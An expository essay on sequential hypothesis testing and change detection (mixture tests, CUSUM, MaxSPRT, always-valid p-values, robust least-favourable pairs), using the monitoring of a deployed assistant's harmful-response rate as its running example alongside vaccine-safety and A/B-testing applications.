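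In our example the prior must give no weight to rates below 1%. An account that bets on 0.2% would grow when the assistant is much safer than promised, and the monitor would raise a false alarm. Wald also used weight functions for the null, putting an average over its distributions in the denominator. This bounds the average false-alarm probability, but the probability under a particular null distribution can exceed that bound. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) explains that this happens because averaging makes the denominator too small.

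The prior affects how fast the test detects a failure but not the false-alarm bound. Suppose 12 of the first 400 responses (3%) were harmful. The ratio designed for 3% is then 193, and the three accounts together hold 91. A prior spread evenly from 1% to 11% gives 42, still enough for an alarm. A prior spread evenly from 1% to 100% gives only 4.2, because nearly all the capital was bet on rates that the data rule out.

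With a continuous prior, the price also rises with the length of the record. The clearest case is normal data with variance 1, where the null says that the mean is zero and the prior on the mean is a standard normal distribution. If $S_n$ is the sum of the observations, the mixture is

$$M_n=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\exp\left(\frac{S_n^2}{2(n+1)}\right),$$

while the likelihood ratio at the best-fitting mean is $\exp(S_n^2/2n)$. The gambler thus falls short of the best bet in hindsight by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{n}$, because the range of means that fit the data shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and only the capital within that range still earns anything. To reject at α = 5%, the sum must lie 3.3 standard deviations from zero after 100 observations and 3.9 after 10,000. A single fixed-sample test requires 1.96.

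Little of this strictness is unnecessary. Robbins and Siegmund showed in 1970 that if the data arrive as a continuous Brownian motion, the probability of crossing the mixture boundary is exactly α. *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) notes that for separate normal observations, this probability is only guaranteed to be at most α. The difference comes from overshoot, which occurs when an observation carries the test statistic past the boundary instead of exactly to it.

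### Letting the data choose the rate

A more obvious remedy is to use whichever rate fits the data best. The generalised likelihood ratio is the largest value of $\Lambda_n^{(q)}$ over all $q \ge 1\%$. If more than 1% of the responses so far were harmful, the maximum occurs when $q$ equals the observed share. For the record with 12 harmful responses out of 400, the ratio is 193, the same as for a test with $q$ fixed at 3% in advance.

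This number no longer means what it did. After one response, the maximum is 100 if the response was harmful (the best-fitting rate is then 100%) and 1 if it was harmless. At a true rate of 1%, its expected value is

$$0.01\times 100+0.99\times 1=1.99,$$

where a test supermartingale allows at most 1. The gambler in effect picks her tickets after the draw.

With a threshold of 20, one harmful response among the first two triggers an alarm, as do two among the first 18 or three among the first 48. If the true rate of harmful responses is exactly 1%, the chance of a false alarm is 2% after two responses, reaches 4.9% after 133 and passes 5% by the 183rd. It tends to 100% as responses accumulate, by the law of the iterated logarithm. The repeated significance tests of the first section had the same defect. For normal data, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects exactly when the generalised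 likelihood ratio exceeds 6.8, so repeating the test after every observation also compares a maximised ratio with a constant threshold.

If the monitor considers only finitely many rates, it can make the threshold $1/\alpha$ valid again by weighting them. It gives each rate $q_i$ a weight $w_i$, with weights that add up to 1, and uses the largest of the products $w_i\Lambda_n^{(q_i)}$. The threshold is valid because this weighted maximum can never exceed the corresponding mixture. Fellouris and Tartakovsky (2012), in *Almost Optimal Sequential Tests of Discrete Composite Hypotheses*, found that the weighted maximum and the mixture perform almost identically when they use the same weights. As the permitted errors shrink, the average length of each test stays within a constant of the shortest possible under every alternative on the list.

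For a continuum of rates, the analyst can let the threshold rise over time, or fix an end date and calculate a constant threshold for that period. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) uses a rising threshold. It also shows that for its boundaries, which are based on a statistic like the maximised ratio, one can always construct a discrete mixture that is at least as sharp. Maximising therefore has no advantage in principle, though it spares the analyst from choosing a prior.

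### Betting on an estimate from the past

Robbins and Siegmund found a third way in the early 1970s. The gambler estimates the rate from the responses she has already seen and uses the estimate for her next bet only:

$$M_n=M_{n-1}\times\frac{\text{probability of response } n \text{ at the rate } \hat q_{n-1}}{\text{probability of response } n \text{ at the rate } 1\%}.$$

The estimate $\hat q_{n-1}$ depends only on the first $n-1$ responses, so it is fixed before response $n$ arrives. As long as it is at least 1%, the inequality for the 1% boundary still applies to this bet. The product is therefore a test supermartingale, and the threshold remains $1/\alpha$.

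If the gambler used the plain observed share as her estimate and the first response was harmful, she would estimate the rate at 100%, and the next harmless response would wipe out her capital for good. A safer rule is to begin as if 3 of 100 earlier responses had been harmful and to raise the estimate to 1% whenever it falls lower. If the first three responses are harmful, they then multiply her capital by 3, 3.96 and 4.90, which brings it to 58, while the test designed for 3% would stand at 27. If the first 200 responses are harmless instead, her estimate falls to 1% and she stops betting. She has 0.27 of her capital left, while the test designed for 3% has 0.017. On the record with 12 harmful responses out of 400, evenly spread, she ends with 85.

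Fellouris and Tartakovsky explain that this method is appealing because it is easy to compute. Mixtures and maximised ratios generally have no simple updating formula, so a monitor may have to recompute them from the whole record or approximate them on a grid of rates, whereas the plug-in ratio needs one multiplication per response. They add that the resulting test is generally less efficient, because an estimate that lags one step behind uses less information than the maximised ratio does.

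For harmful-or-harmless data, the difference is smaller than this suggests, because every mixture is itself a plug-in ratio. When a harmful response arrives, the account for rate $q$ grows by the factor $q/0.01$, so the total grows by $\bar q/0.01$, where $\bar q$ is the average rate weighted by the current balances. The mixture is thus a plug-in ratio with $\bar q$ as its estimate, computed from past data only. The plug-in method's loss here depends on how the estimate is chosen. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) describes adjusting bets along the way as building up a mixing distribution from the data, whereas the older mixture method requires one in advance.

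### Tests of power one

The lowest rate the three accounts bet on is 2%, so an assistant with a true rate of 1.2% may still never trigger an alarm. A prior with positive density at every rate above 1% fixes this. For any true rate $p$ above 1%, the prior gives some weight to rates $q$ close enough to $p$ that $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$ is smaller than $\mathrm{KL}(p,1\%)$. The accounts that bet on those rates grow exponentially, so the total eventually passes any threshold.

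The result is a power-one test, which stops only to reject the null. It rejects with probability at most α under the null and with probability one under every alternative. Darling and Robbins introduced such tests in 1967. They suit monitoring that continues for as long as a system is in use. The developer no longer has to set an indifference zone, but she never receives a verdict that the assistant is sound.

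How long must such a test take? Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, give a lower bound that holds for any null set $\mathcal P$ and any alternative distribution $Q$, provided the observations are independent and identically distributed:

$$E_Q[T]\ \ge\ \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}(Q,\mathcal P)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\inf}(Q,\mathcal P)=\inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathrm{KL}(Q,P).$$

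The denominator of the bound is the smallest KL divergence from $Q$ to any member of the null. The proof applies the previous section's argument for two-sided tests to each $P$ in the null. The alarm has probability 1 under $Q$ and at most α under $P$, so the numerator is $\log(1/\alpha)$. Each $P$ gives a bound, and the strongest comes from the $P$ that is hardest to distinguish from $Q$.

In the assistant example, the hardest member is always the rate of 1%. The figures for a test designed for the true rate (765 responses at 2%, 228 at 3% and 21 at 10%) are therefore lower limits for any test with a 5% false-alarm bound. For an assistant with a rate of 1.1%, the limit is about 61,000 responses.

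A mixture approaches these limits as α goes to zero, because the loss from not knowing the rate stays fixed or grows slowly while $\log(1/\alpha)$ increases. The three accounts need up to 37% more responses than a test designed for the true rate at α = 5%, but at most 8% more at α = one in a million. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the limit is attainable for many other problems, including some where the null is too large to describe with a few parameters. Fast long-run growth of the evidence is not enough to attain the limit. They construct a test for normal data whose evidence eventually grows at the best possible rate, but only after an idle period whose length depends on the first observation. The test still has power one, but the idle period and the time to an alarm both have infinite means.

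### Farrell's bound

For failures very close to the boundary, no test can keep pace with $\log(1/\alpha)/\mathrm{KL}$. Roger Farrell proved this in 1964 for one-sided tests on a single parameter. If α stays fixed and the true rate approaches 1%, the expected time of any power-one test must, for some rates arbitrarily close to the boundary, be at least of the order

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}}\log\log\frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}},$$

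where KL is the divergence of the true rate from 1%.

The law of the iterated logarithm suggests where the double logarithm comes from. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the number of harmful responses among the first $n$ exceeds $0.01n$ by nearly $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 n\log\log n}$ again and again, where $\sigma^2 = 0.0099$ is the variance of a single response. If a sound assistant is to have at most a 5% chance of ever crossing the alarm boundary, the boundary cannot stay below those peaks. An assistant whose rate is $0.01+\Delta$ builds up an excess of about $\Delta n$. For that excess to clear the peaks, $n$ must be at least about $2\sigma^2\log\log n/\Delta^2$, which is approximately $\log\log n$ divided by the KL divergence.

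Agrawal and colleagues use a different argument, which amounts to keeping a budget of false alarms. Consider a sequence of failing assistants, each with an excess over 1% smaller than the last by a factor of $e$. The test must catch each of them, and each has its own stretch of time in which the alarm will probably come. If the test usually stops in a certain stretch under the failing assistant, it must sometimes stop there under the sound one too, with probability at least

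$$\tfrac14\,e^{-2E[T]\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The proof spaces out the assistants on the list so that their stretches do not overlap. If the test caught every assistant within a fixed multiple of $1/\mathrm{KL}$, each stretch would add the same amount to the false-alarm probability, and infinitely many stretches would push the total above any α. The amount added by the $i$-th stretch must therefore shrink as $i$ grows, roughly like $1/i$ or faster, which requires $E[T]\times\mathrm{KL}$ to grow like $\log i$. Since the excess of the $i$-th assistant is about $e^{-i}$, $\log i$ is the double logarithm in Farrell's bound.

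The argument needs a sequence of alternatives that approach the same member of the null, but it does not need a parametric family. Agrawal and colleagues show with a counterexample that some such condition is necessary. They pair each alternative with its own null distribution and give every pair two outcomes that no other pair can produce. The first observation then identifies the pair, so the monitor can run an ordinary test between two simple hypotheses, and the double logarithm disappears. Where the condition holds, their theorem is stronger than Farrell's because, along every such sequence, all but a vanishing share of the alternatives require the extra observations that the double logarithm represents.

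Robbins and Siegmund showed in 1974 that a mixture can attain Farrell's rate, if its prior puts enough capital near the boundary. The standard normal prior does not. It pays a factor of $\sqrt n$, which costs a single logarithm where the bound asks for a double one. Their prior for a normal mean θ has a density proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|\theta|\,\log\frac{1}{|\theta|}\,\left(\log\log\frac{1}{|\theta|}\right)^2}$$

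near zero. Its weight between $e^{-i-1}$ and $e^{-i}$ is about $1/(i\log^2 i)$, which adds up to a finite total and still falls slowly enough that the log of the price is close to $\log i$. The gambler spends her capital almost exactly as the lower bound says she must spend her false-alarm budget. To get the best of both limits, one can run this test and another that is optimal for small α side by side, each at level α/2. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the first alarm from either inherits both properties.

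For a working monitor, the double logarithm matters much less than the divergence in the denominator. At a rate of 1.1%, $\log\log(1/\mathrm{KL})$ is 2.3, while log 20 is 3.0. Ignoring constants, the double logarithm exceeds log 20 only when the true rate is within 0.0007 percentage points of the promised limit. Most developers will name the smallest excess worth detecting long before that, because a rate of 1.1% already requires 61,000 responses.

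### Vaccine safety: a maximised ratio with an end date

From 2005, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a group of health plans, checked new vaccines for side effects while doctors were giving them. Its statisticians had first chosen Wald's test, which requires a guess at the size of the risk. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues replaced the guess with the size that maximised the likelihood ratio, and called the method the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. They published the theory in 2011, after several years of use.

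The null hypothesis is that the vaccine adds no risk, and the alternative is any relative risk above 1. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* sets out the steps. At each look, the analyst finds the relative risk that fits the data best and computes the log likelihood ratio against no added risk, or records zero if the best fit shows no increase. A signal occurs when this number exceeds a critical value. For rare events that follow a Poisson distribution, with $c$ events observed and $\mu$ expected, the number is

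$$c\log\frac{c}{\mu}-(c-\mu)\quad\text{if } c>\mu.$$

Twelve events where five were expected give 3.5.

The threshold $1/\alpha$ does not hold for a maximised ratio, so the analyst computes the critical value before surveillance begins, from α, the number of looks and the expected sample size at each. In the assistant example, a threshold of 20 would be enough for a monitor that shuts down after 133 responses, but a much longer period would require a higher one. The calculation is possible because the surveillance has a planned end, which also means that the method is not a power-one test and can miss a small added risk. The early looks also use up much of the permitted false-alarm probability. In the same example, the first two responses account for two of the five percentage points. A rule that allows no signal before, say, the third event leaves those points available for later looks.

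*Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, by Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, describes an early application. Eight health plans updated their records every week, and the test ran on the pooled data for a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents. Brown and colleagues replayed six years of records from about eight million insured people to find out whether the method could detect known dangers. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports that the test found the known side effects of four out of five drugs and gave no signal for two drugs included as negative controls. Seven drugs are too few to estimate either error rate, but the replay used real records with their delays and gaps.

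Leite (2018) reviewed 31 systems for near real-time vaccine surveillance and found the Poisson version of the test in 44% of cases and a binomial version in 24%. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied the method monthly and compared cases after vaccination with background rates from earlier records.

Such comparisons need an accurate background rate, which corresponds to the 1% in our example. While developing its system, the Vaccine Safety Datalink tested its methods on an old whooping-cough vaccine known to cause seizures more often than its successor. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the analysis made the old vaccine look safer. Recorded seizure rates had risen strongly over the years, most likely because the health plans had become better at collecting data. Sequential corrections cannot fix a wrong baseline. Leite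 found that only 75% of studies addressed confounding, mostly by adjusting the expected rate.

### Online experiments: a mixture without an end date

An experiment that shows half of a website's visitors a new page and half the old one has no natural end date, and the people who run it look at the results whenever they like. Ramesh Johari, Leo Pekelis and David Walsh chose a mixture test for this setting, and the testing company Optimizely put it into its commercial platform in January 2015. *Peeking at A/B tests* (2017), a summary of their later conference paper, gives as one reason that customers want different balances between speed and the ability to find small effects, so the platform cannot choose one sample size or stopping rule for all of them.

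Let $D$ be the difference between the two observed conversion rates and $V$ its estimated variance. With a normal prior of variance $\tau^2$ on the true difference, the mixture is approximately

$$M=\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+\tau^2}}\;\exp\left(\frac{\tau^2D^2}{2V(V+\tau^2)}\right).$$

The platform displays an "always valid" p-value, which is 1 divided by the largest value $M$ has reached so far. Suppose 10.0% of 10,000 visitors buy something on the old page and 11.0% of another 10,000 buy something on the new one. Let τ be one percentage point. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.02. $M$ is now 3.7, so if it has never been higher, the always valid p-value is 0.27. The customer can keep watching, and if the difference is real, the p-value will eventually fall below any level she chooses.

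*Always Valid Inference* compared the mixture test with a fixed test on more than 40,000 past experiments, with α = 10%. For each experiment, it treated the observed effect as the true one and calculated the sample that a fixed test would need for 80% power. The mixture test sometimes finished sooner than this fixed test but could also take two to three times as long. When the fixed test's sample was instead based on an effect misjudged by 30% or 50%, the mixture test was usually much faster. The second comparison is closer to practice, since experimenters don't know the effect in advance. Moderate errors in the prior mattered little. In simulations, a prior variance wrong by a factor of 10 lengthened the average test by less than 10%, and one wrong by a factor of 1,000 roughly doubled it.

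The false-alarm guarantee is less exact here than in the assistant example. Under the null hypothesis, both pages have the same conversion rate, but that rate is unknown, so the formula treats $D$ as normally distributed. This works well with thousands of purchases but is doubtful for harms that occur once in a hundred responses, where the first three or four events can determine the test's result.

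Bayesian statisticians call a mixture a Bayes factor, and some platforms prefer to interpret it that way. Multiplying it by the prior odds that a new page makes a difference gives the odds after seeing the data. Deng, Lu and colleagues proved that this interpretation remains valid with early stopping. In their simulation of 100,000 experiments, results with a Bayes factor near 2.1 came from real effects 2.1 times as often as from null ones, whether or not experiments were stopped early. The Bayesian guarantee is about the share of discoveries that are false, and it depends on prior odds that a platform can estimate from its past experiments. The threshold $1/\alpha$ limits the chance of a false alarm in each experiment, whatever the prior odds are. Only this second guarantee is available for a single deployed system with no comparable history.

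Mixture tests, earlier used to compare web pages, have since been used to monitor software releases. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a system that releases a new feature of a mobile app first to 1% of users and then, in an example schedule, to 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone. At each stage, a mixture test compares crashes, successful logins and orders with those of a control group. Sessions from the same user resemble each other, so a likelihood ratio that assumes independent observations would overstate the evidence. The system therefore estimates the variance by leaving out one group of users at a time and measuring how much the result changes.

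## 1954–1986: detecting a system that starts sound and then fails

### What a good record costs

A deployed assistant may be sound for months and then start to fail, for example after an update. As the first section showed, the one-sided test of 3% against 1% then detects the failure late, because new evidence of failure must first offset the evidence accumulated while the assistant was sound.

After 10,000 sound responses, the log likelihood ratio averages about −92, give or take 11. If the rate then rises to 3%, the log ratio has to climb from there to log 20, about 3.0, at 0.01316 per response. This takes

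$$\frac{92.2+3.0}{0.01316}\approx 7{,}200$$

further responses, about 217 of them harmful. The test raises an alarm only when the harmful share of the whole record exceeds roughly 1.8%, and the 10,000 early responses keep that share down. There is nothing wrong with the evidence. A log ratio of −92 shows beyond doubt that the assistant has not been failing at 3% since the start, but the operator wants to know whether it is failing now.

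A mixture over failure rates helps somewhat. At this length of record, a normal mixture like the one in the previous section needs an excess of about four standard deviations, which takes roughly 2,000 responses to accumulate. But the standard deviation grows with the square root of the record's length, so after a million sound responses the delay would be more than 20,000 responses.

### Page's rule

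Factories had this problem long before software did. From the 1920s, Walter Shewhart's control charts tested each batch of products separately, so earlier good batches could not mask a bad one. But the charts did not combine the evidence from several mildly suspicious batches in a row. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule that accumulates evidence of failure but not evidence of soundness.

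Page's idea was to run Wald's test over and over. The lower threshold for the log likelihood ratio is zero. Whenever the sum falls to zero or below, the test accepts the null, and the monitor discards the record and starts a new test with the next response. Only a rejection ends the monitoring. With $Z_n$ as the change in the log likelihood ratio caused by response $n$, the whole procedure is

$$W_n=\max(0,\;W_{n-1}+Z_n),\qquad W_0=0,$$

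with an alarm as soon as $W_n\ge b$. This is the CUSUM rule, short for cumulative sum. In the example, a harmful response raises $W$ by 1.099, and 54 harmless ones in a row bring it back to zero. An assistant at 1% spends nearly half its time at zero, and 10,000 good responses earn it no more credit than 100.

The sum restarts at zero because carrying a negative sum forward would leave the test further from the threshold than a test that starts now, which could only delay the alarm. According to *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, Page chose zero on intuitive grounds and others later proved that it was the best choice.

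The same rule follows from treating the time of the change as an unknown parameter. If the failure began after response $k$, the log likelihood ratio against "no failure" is the sum of the $Z_i$ from $k+1$ onwards. Maximising over $k$ gives

$$W_n=\max_{0\le k\le n}\;\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}Z_i,$$

where the empty sum for $k=n$ counts as zero. The two formulas agree because the recursion discards the past exactly when doing so raises the sum. When an alarm comes, the maximising $k$ also gives the operator an estimate of when the failure began.

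### A new gambler for every response

CUSUM uses a maximised likelihood ratio, so Ville's inequality does not apply to it. It still has a guaranteed minimum average run length, which we can prove by adding more gamblers. Suppose a new gambler arrives before every response, starts with a capital of 1 and bets from then on that the rate is 3%. With $b=\log\gamma$, CUSUM raises an alarm when the richest gambler's capital reaches γ.

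After $n$ responses, the gamblers have brought $n$ units to the table. If the true rate is 1%, all their games are fair, so their total capital $R_n$ also has the expected value $n$. Stopping at the time $T$ of the alarm does not change this. At that time, one gambler alone owns at least γ, so

$$E[T]=E[R_T]\ge\gamma.$$

At rates below 1% the games are unfavourable and $E[T]\ge E[R_T]$, so the bound covers the whole null. The survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) uses this argument for the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which raises an alarm when the gamblers' total capital reaches a threshold. Gary Lorden had earlier proved a more general result for CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that he took any one-sided test with a false-alarm probability of at most α and started a fresh copy at every observation. The first alarm from any copy then comes after at least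 1/α observations on average. CUSUM is the special case in which the copies are one-sided versions of Wald's test.

For an average run length of at least 10,000 responses, the threshold is log 10,000, or 9.21, and an alarm requires at least nine harmful responses. The actual average run length at this threshold is about 1.6 million responses. The guaranteed figure is so much lower because the proof counts only the richest gambler's capital. A gambler loses only 2% of her capital on each harmless response, so those who arrived dozens of responses before or after the richest gambler are nearly as rich, and together they hold more than a hundred times as much as she does.

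### The shortest worst-case delay

No rule with a given average run length has the shortest delay for every possible time of failure. A rule can always favour some times over others. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, therefore judged a rule by its worst case. If the assistant fails after response ν, his criterion is

$$D(T)=\sup_{\nu}\;\sup_{\text{histories}}\;E_\nu\big[(T-\nu)^+\,\big|\,X_1,\dots,X_\nu\big],$$

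the expected delay for the least convenient time of failure and the least convenient sequence of marks before it. For the one-sided test with its threshold of 20, this is infinite, because a longer good record always means a longer delay. For CUSUM, the worst history is any that leaves $W$ at zero, and the delay is then the same as for an assistant that fails from its first response. Dividing the threshold by the drift gives

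$$D\approx\frac{\log\gamma}{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{9.21}{0.01316}\approx 700\text{ responses}.$$

A more exact calculation gives about 655 responses, because restarting at zero shortens the delay more than overshoot lengthens it. If the system fails after a long period of working soundly, $W$ is usually already a little above zero, and the average delay is about 630 responses. The one-sided test's average delay is 7,200 when the failure comes after 10,000 responses.

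Lorden proved that as γ grows, no rule with an average run length of at least γ can improve on $\log\gamma/\mathrm{KL}$ by more than a vanishing fraction. Fifteen years later, *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) showed that CUSUM is optimal for every finite γ. If its threshold makes the average run length exactly γ, no rule with an average run length of at least γ has a shorter worst-case delay.

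The exact result is more useful here. A threshold of about 4.2 is enough for an average run length of 10,000, with a worst-case delay of only about 280 responses. An operator who relies on the general bound and sets the threshold at log γ waits more than twice as long as necessary, though she gets far fewer false alarms. It is better to choose the threshold by calculating or simulating the run length.

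Shewhart's charts can be slower than CUSUM to detect a failure because they ignore earlier batches. A chart that looks at separate batches of 100 responses and raises an alarm at five harmful ones has an average run length of about 29,000 responses. It takes about 550 responses to detect a harmful-response rate of 3%, while CUSUM with the same average run length takes about 350.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call Lorden's criterion pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible history. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder one that averages over the histories without an alarm and takes the worst case only over the time of failure. The choice between them depends on what might cause the failure. *Quickest Change Detection* describes a later result by Moustakides in which an adversary picks the time of failure, and the delay is Lorden's if the adversary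 can see the observations and Pollak's otherwise. The two delays are equal for CUSUM, so the choice of criterion matters mainly when comparing CUSUM with other rules. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that CUSUM has a shorter average delay than the Shiryaev–Roberts rule when the change comes early and a longer one when it comes late.

Moustakides's theorem assumes that the observations are independent, that their distributions before and after the change are known, and that the failure lasts. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that average delay is the wrong criterion for a temporary failure that the monitor must catch before it ends. If the assistant's rate is 3% for only 200 responses, $W$ rises by about 2.6 on average, well short of either threshold above. The probability of an alarm within those 200 responses is a better measure.

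### When a false alarm is acceptable

CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because even a sound system will at some point give nine harmful responses in a row, which is enough to trigger an alarm whatever came before. If the operator restarts the monitor after each false alarm, the long-run rate is one false alarm per average run length. For a hundred sound assistants that each give 1,000 responses a day, an average run length of 10,000 responses means about ten false alarms a day. The threshold of 9.21 would reduce this to about one every 16 days.

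This trade-off is reasonable if an alarm only prompts someone to read a sample of responses and restart the monitor. The operator can then set the threshold according to how many such checks her staff can handle. The trade-off is much worse if an alarm permanently removes the assistant from service or counts as proof that the developer broke a promise. In those cases, the operator should want a bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

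Such a bound is possible with a delay shorter than 7,200 responses. Give the gambler who arrives before response $k$ only $1/(k(k+1))$ instead of a full unit. All the stakes, including those of gamblers still to come, then add up to 1, and the total capital is a test supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, an alarm at a total of 20 keeps the lifetime false-alarm probability at 5%. If the assistant fails after 10,000 sound responses, the gambler arriving at that moment has about $10^{-8}$ and must multiply it by two billion to reach 20. At a rate of 3%, this takes her about 1,650 responses on average, and the alarm comes no later. After a million sound responses, it takes about 2,350. The delay still grows without limit, but only with the logarithm of the time in service. If an operator can tolerate this delay, I see little reason to give up the lifetime bound.

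An operator who knows how often comparable assistants fail can also use a rule from Albert Shiryaev's work in the 1960s, which assumes that the time of the change has a known probability distribution. The rule raises an alarm when the probability that the change has already happened, given the data, reaches 1 − α. *Quickest Change Detection* shows that the chance of an alarm before the change is then at most α. This chance is averaged over the assumed distribution of failure times, so the bound may not hold if that distribution is wrong.

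Another approach is to fix the delay that the operator can accept for a given failure and look for the rule with the fewest false alarms. Mei (2006) does this in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*. This suits an operator who knows how many harmful responses she can tolerate but has no strong view on false alarms.

### When the new failure rate is unknown

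CUSUM, like Wald's test, has to be designed for a specific failure rate. *Change Detection Algorithms* lists three ways to choose it: the smallest change worth detecting, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. A wrong guess weakens this test too. With a design rate of 3% and a threshold of 9.21, an assistant whose failure rate rises to 1.5% sets off an alarm after about 18,000 responses on average.

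The remedies from the previous section still work, but there are now two unknowns, the time of the failure and its size. For a short list of possible rates, the monitor can run one CUSUM for each and stop at the first alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that this is the same as maximising the likelihood ratio over the list. The earlier proof still applies if each arriving gambler splits her unit equally among bets on 2%, 3% and 10%. It guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 when each CUSUM has the threshold log 30,000, or 10.3.

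| Rate after the change | CUSUM designed for 3% | Three CUSUMs, at most | CUSUM designed for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,500 | 2,440 | 2,160 |
| 3% | 655 | 740 | 655 |
| 10% | 104 | 71 | 63 |

The figures are average delays for a change that occurs when $W$ is zero, with thresholds set by the general bound to guarantee an average run length of 10,000. Using three CUSUMs adds 85 responses to the delay if the guess of 3% is right, and shortens the delay by about a third if the rate is 10%.

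For a continuum of rates, Lorden maximised over both the rate and the time of the change. He showed that, as γ grows, the resulting rule achieves the best possible delay to first order for every rate. The guarantee on false alarms is harder to get. If the smallest rate of interest is 2%, his general inequality requires a threshold of about 17.6, compared with 9.21 for a known rate. Bartroff and Tartakovsky consider the inequality usually far too pessimistic, but their sharper approximation does not guarantee the run length. Pollak and Siegmund's 1975 mixture version averages the likelihood ratio over the rates and maximises only over the time of the change, so the threshold log γ remains valid.

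Both versions lose the simple recursion because the best-fitting rate depends on when the failure is assumed to have begun, so the monitor must track many possible starting times. This is manageable with harmful-or-harmless data, because the maximum always starts at a harmful response, and 10,000 responses from a sound system contain only about 100 of those. With richer data, the computation grows with the length of the whole record. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that a monitor can search only a window of recent observations and still reach the best first-order delay, provided the window is long enough for the permitted false-alarm rate. In our example, the window would need to cover at least about 2,350 responses to catch a rise to 2%.

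Lorden and Pollak later returned to betting on an estimate from past data, which takes less computation. Choosing how much past data to use is difficult, because an estimate from the whole record reacts slowly to a change, while the last 50 responses would include only one or two harmful ones even at a rate of 3%, too few for a reliable estimate. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) combines windows of several lengths and adjusts their weights as data arrive. Within each window, it uses a predictive distribution instead of a single estimated rate to account for uncertainty in the estimate.

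All these rules assume that a guarantee at the 1% boundary holds for the whole null. For nulls without such a boundary, robust change detection uses CUSUM with a least-favourable pair of distributions, if one exists. E-detectors also cover nulls with no such pair, by extending the method in which a new gambler arrives at each step.

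## 1965–2011: reducing composite tests to a least-favourable pair

The tests so far had to account for every rate up to 1%, but their likelihood ratios used only the 1% rate itself. This works because a response is either harmful or harmless and we assumed that the grader marks it correctly. Real graders make mistakes, and if the operator does not know how often or on which responses, she knows only roughly how the marks are distributed, even for an assistant whose true rate is exactly 1%. From 1965 onwards, the Swiss statistician Peter Huber and others worked out when such a problem still reduces to a test between two single distributions.

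### Two inequalities

Let $\mathcal P_0$ be the set of distributions that the null allows for one observation $X$, and $\mathcal P_1$ the set that the alternative allows. A least-favourable pair consists of a distribution $Q_0$ from $\mathcal P_0$ and a distribution $Q_1$ from $\mathcal P_1$, with likelihood ratio $\ell(x)=q_1(x)/q_0(x)$, such that for every threshold $t$

$$P(\ell(X)\ge t)\le Q_0(\ell(X)\ge t)\quad\text{for all }P\in\mathcal P_0,$$

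$$P(\ell(X)\ge t)\ge Q_1(\ell(X)\ge t)\quad\text{for all }P\in\mathcal P_1.$$

No distribution in the null produces high ratios more often than $Q_0$, and no distribution in the alternative produces them less often than $Q_1$. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, point out that the pair both defines the ratio in these inequalities and supplies the worst-case probabilities. The same two distributions must also be worst at every threshold. This is a strong requirement, and some sets have no such pair.

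The easiest cases are families with a monotone likelihood ratio. These are distributions indexed by a single parameter θ such that, for any two values of θ, the ratio of the density at the higher value to the density at the lower value never falls as some statistic $s(x)$ rises. For the failure rate, $s(x)$ can be the number of harmful responses, and for the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, it can be the observation itself. If the null is $\theta\le\theta_0$ and the alternative is $\theta\ge\theta_1$, with $\theta_0<\theta_1$, the least-favourable pair consists of the distributions at $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$.

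To check this, take some $\theta<\theta_0$ and split the observations at any value of $s$ into an upper and a lower part. The density ratio of $\theta_0$ to $\theta$ rises with $s$, so it is at least 1 throughout the upper part or at most 1 throughout the lower part. Either way, $\theta_0$ gives the upper part at least as much probability as $\theta$ does. High values of $\ell$ correspond to high values of $s$, which proves the first inequality, and the second follows in the same way. For the assistant with a perfect grader, the pair is 1% and 3%. The Cauchy location family, whose tails are very heavy, does not have this order. The density ratio between two locations returns to 1 at both extremes, so a huge observation is hardly evidence for either location.

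### From one observation to the stopped test

The inequalities concern a single observation, but a sequential test's stopping time depends on all the observations. We can extend the ordering to the whole sequence with the shared random numbers from the second section. For each observation, we draw a number between 0 and 1 and use it in two runs of the test, one under some $P$ in the null and one under $Q_0$. If the number is 0.9, each run uses the log likelihood ratio at the 90th percentile of its own distribution. By the first inequality, no percentile under $P$ is higher than the same percentile under $Q_0$, so the sum in the $P$ run never exceeds the sum in the $Q_0$ run.

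Thus, as before, every false alarm under $P$ comes with one under $Q_0$, so the false-alarm probability is highest at $Q_0$. Likewise, the miss probability is highest at $Q_1$. The error bounds of Wald's test for the simple hypotheses $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ therefore hold for every distribution in the two sets.

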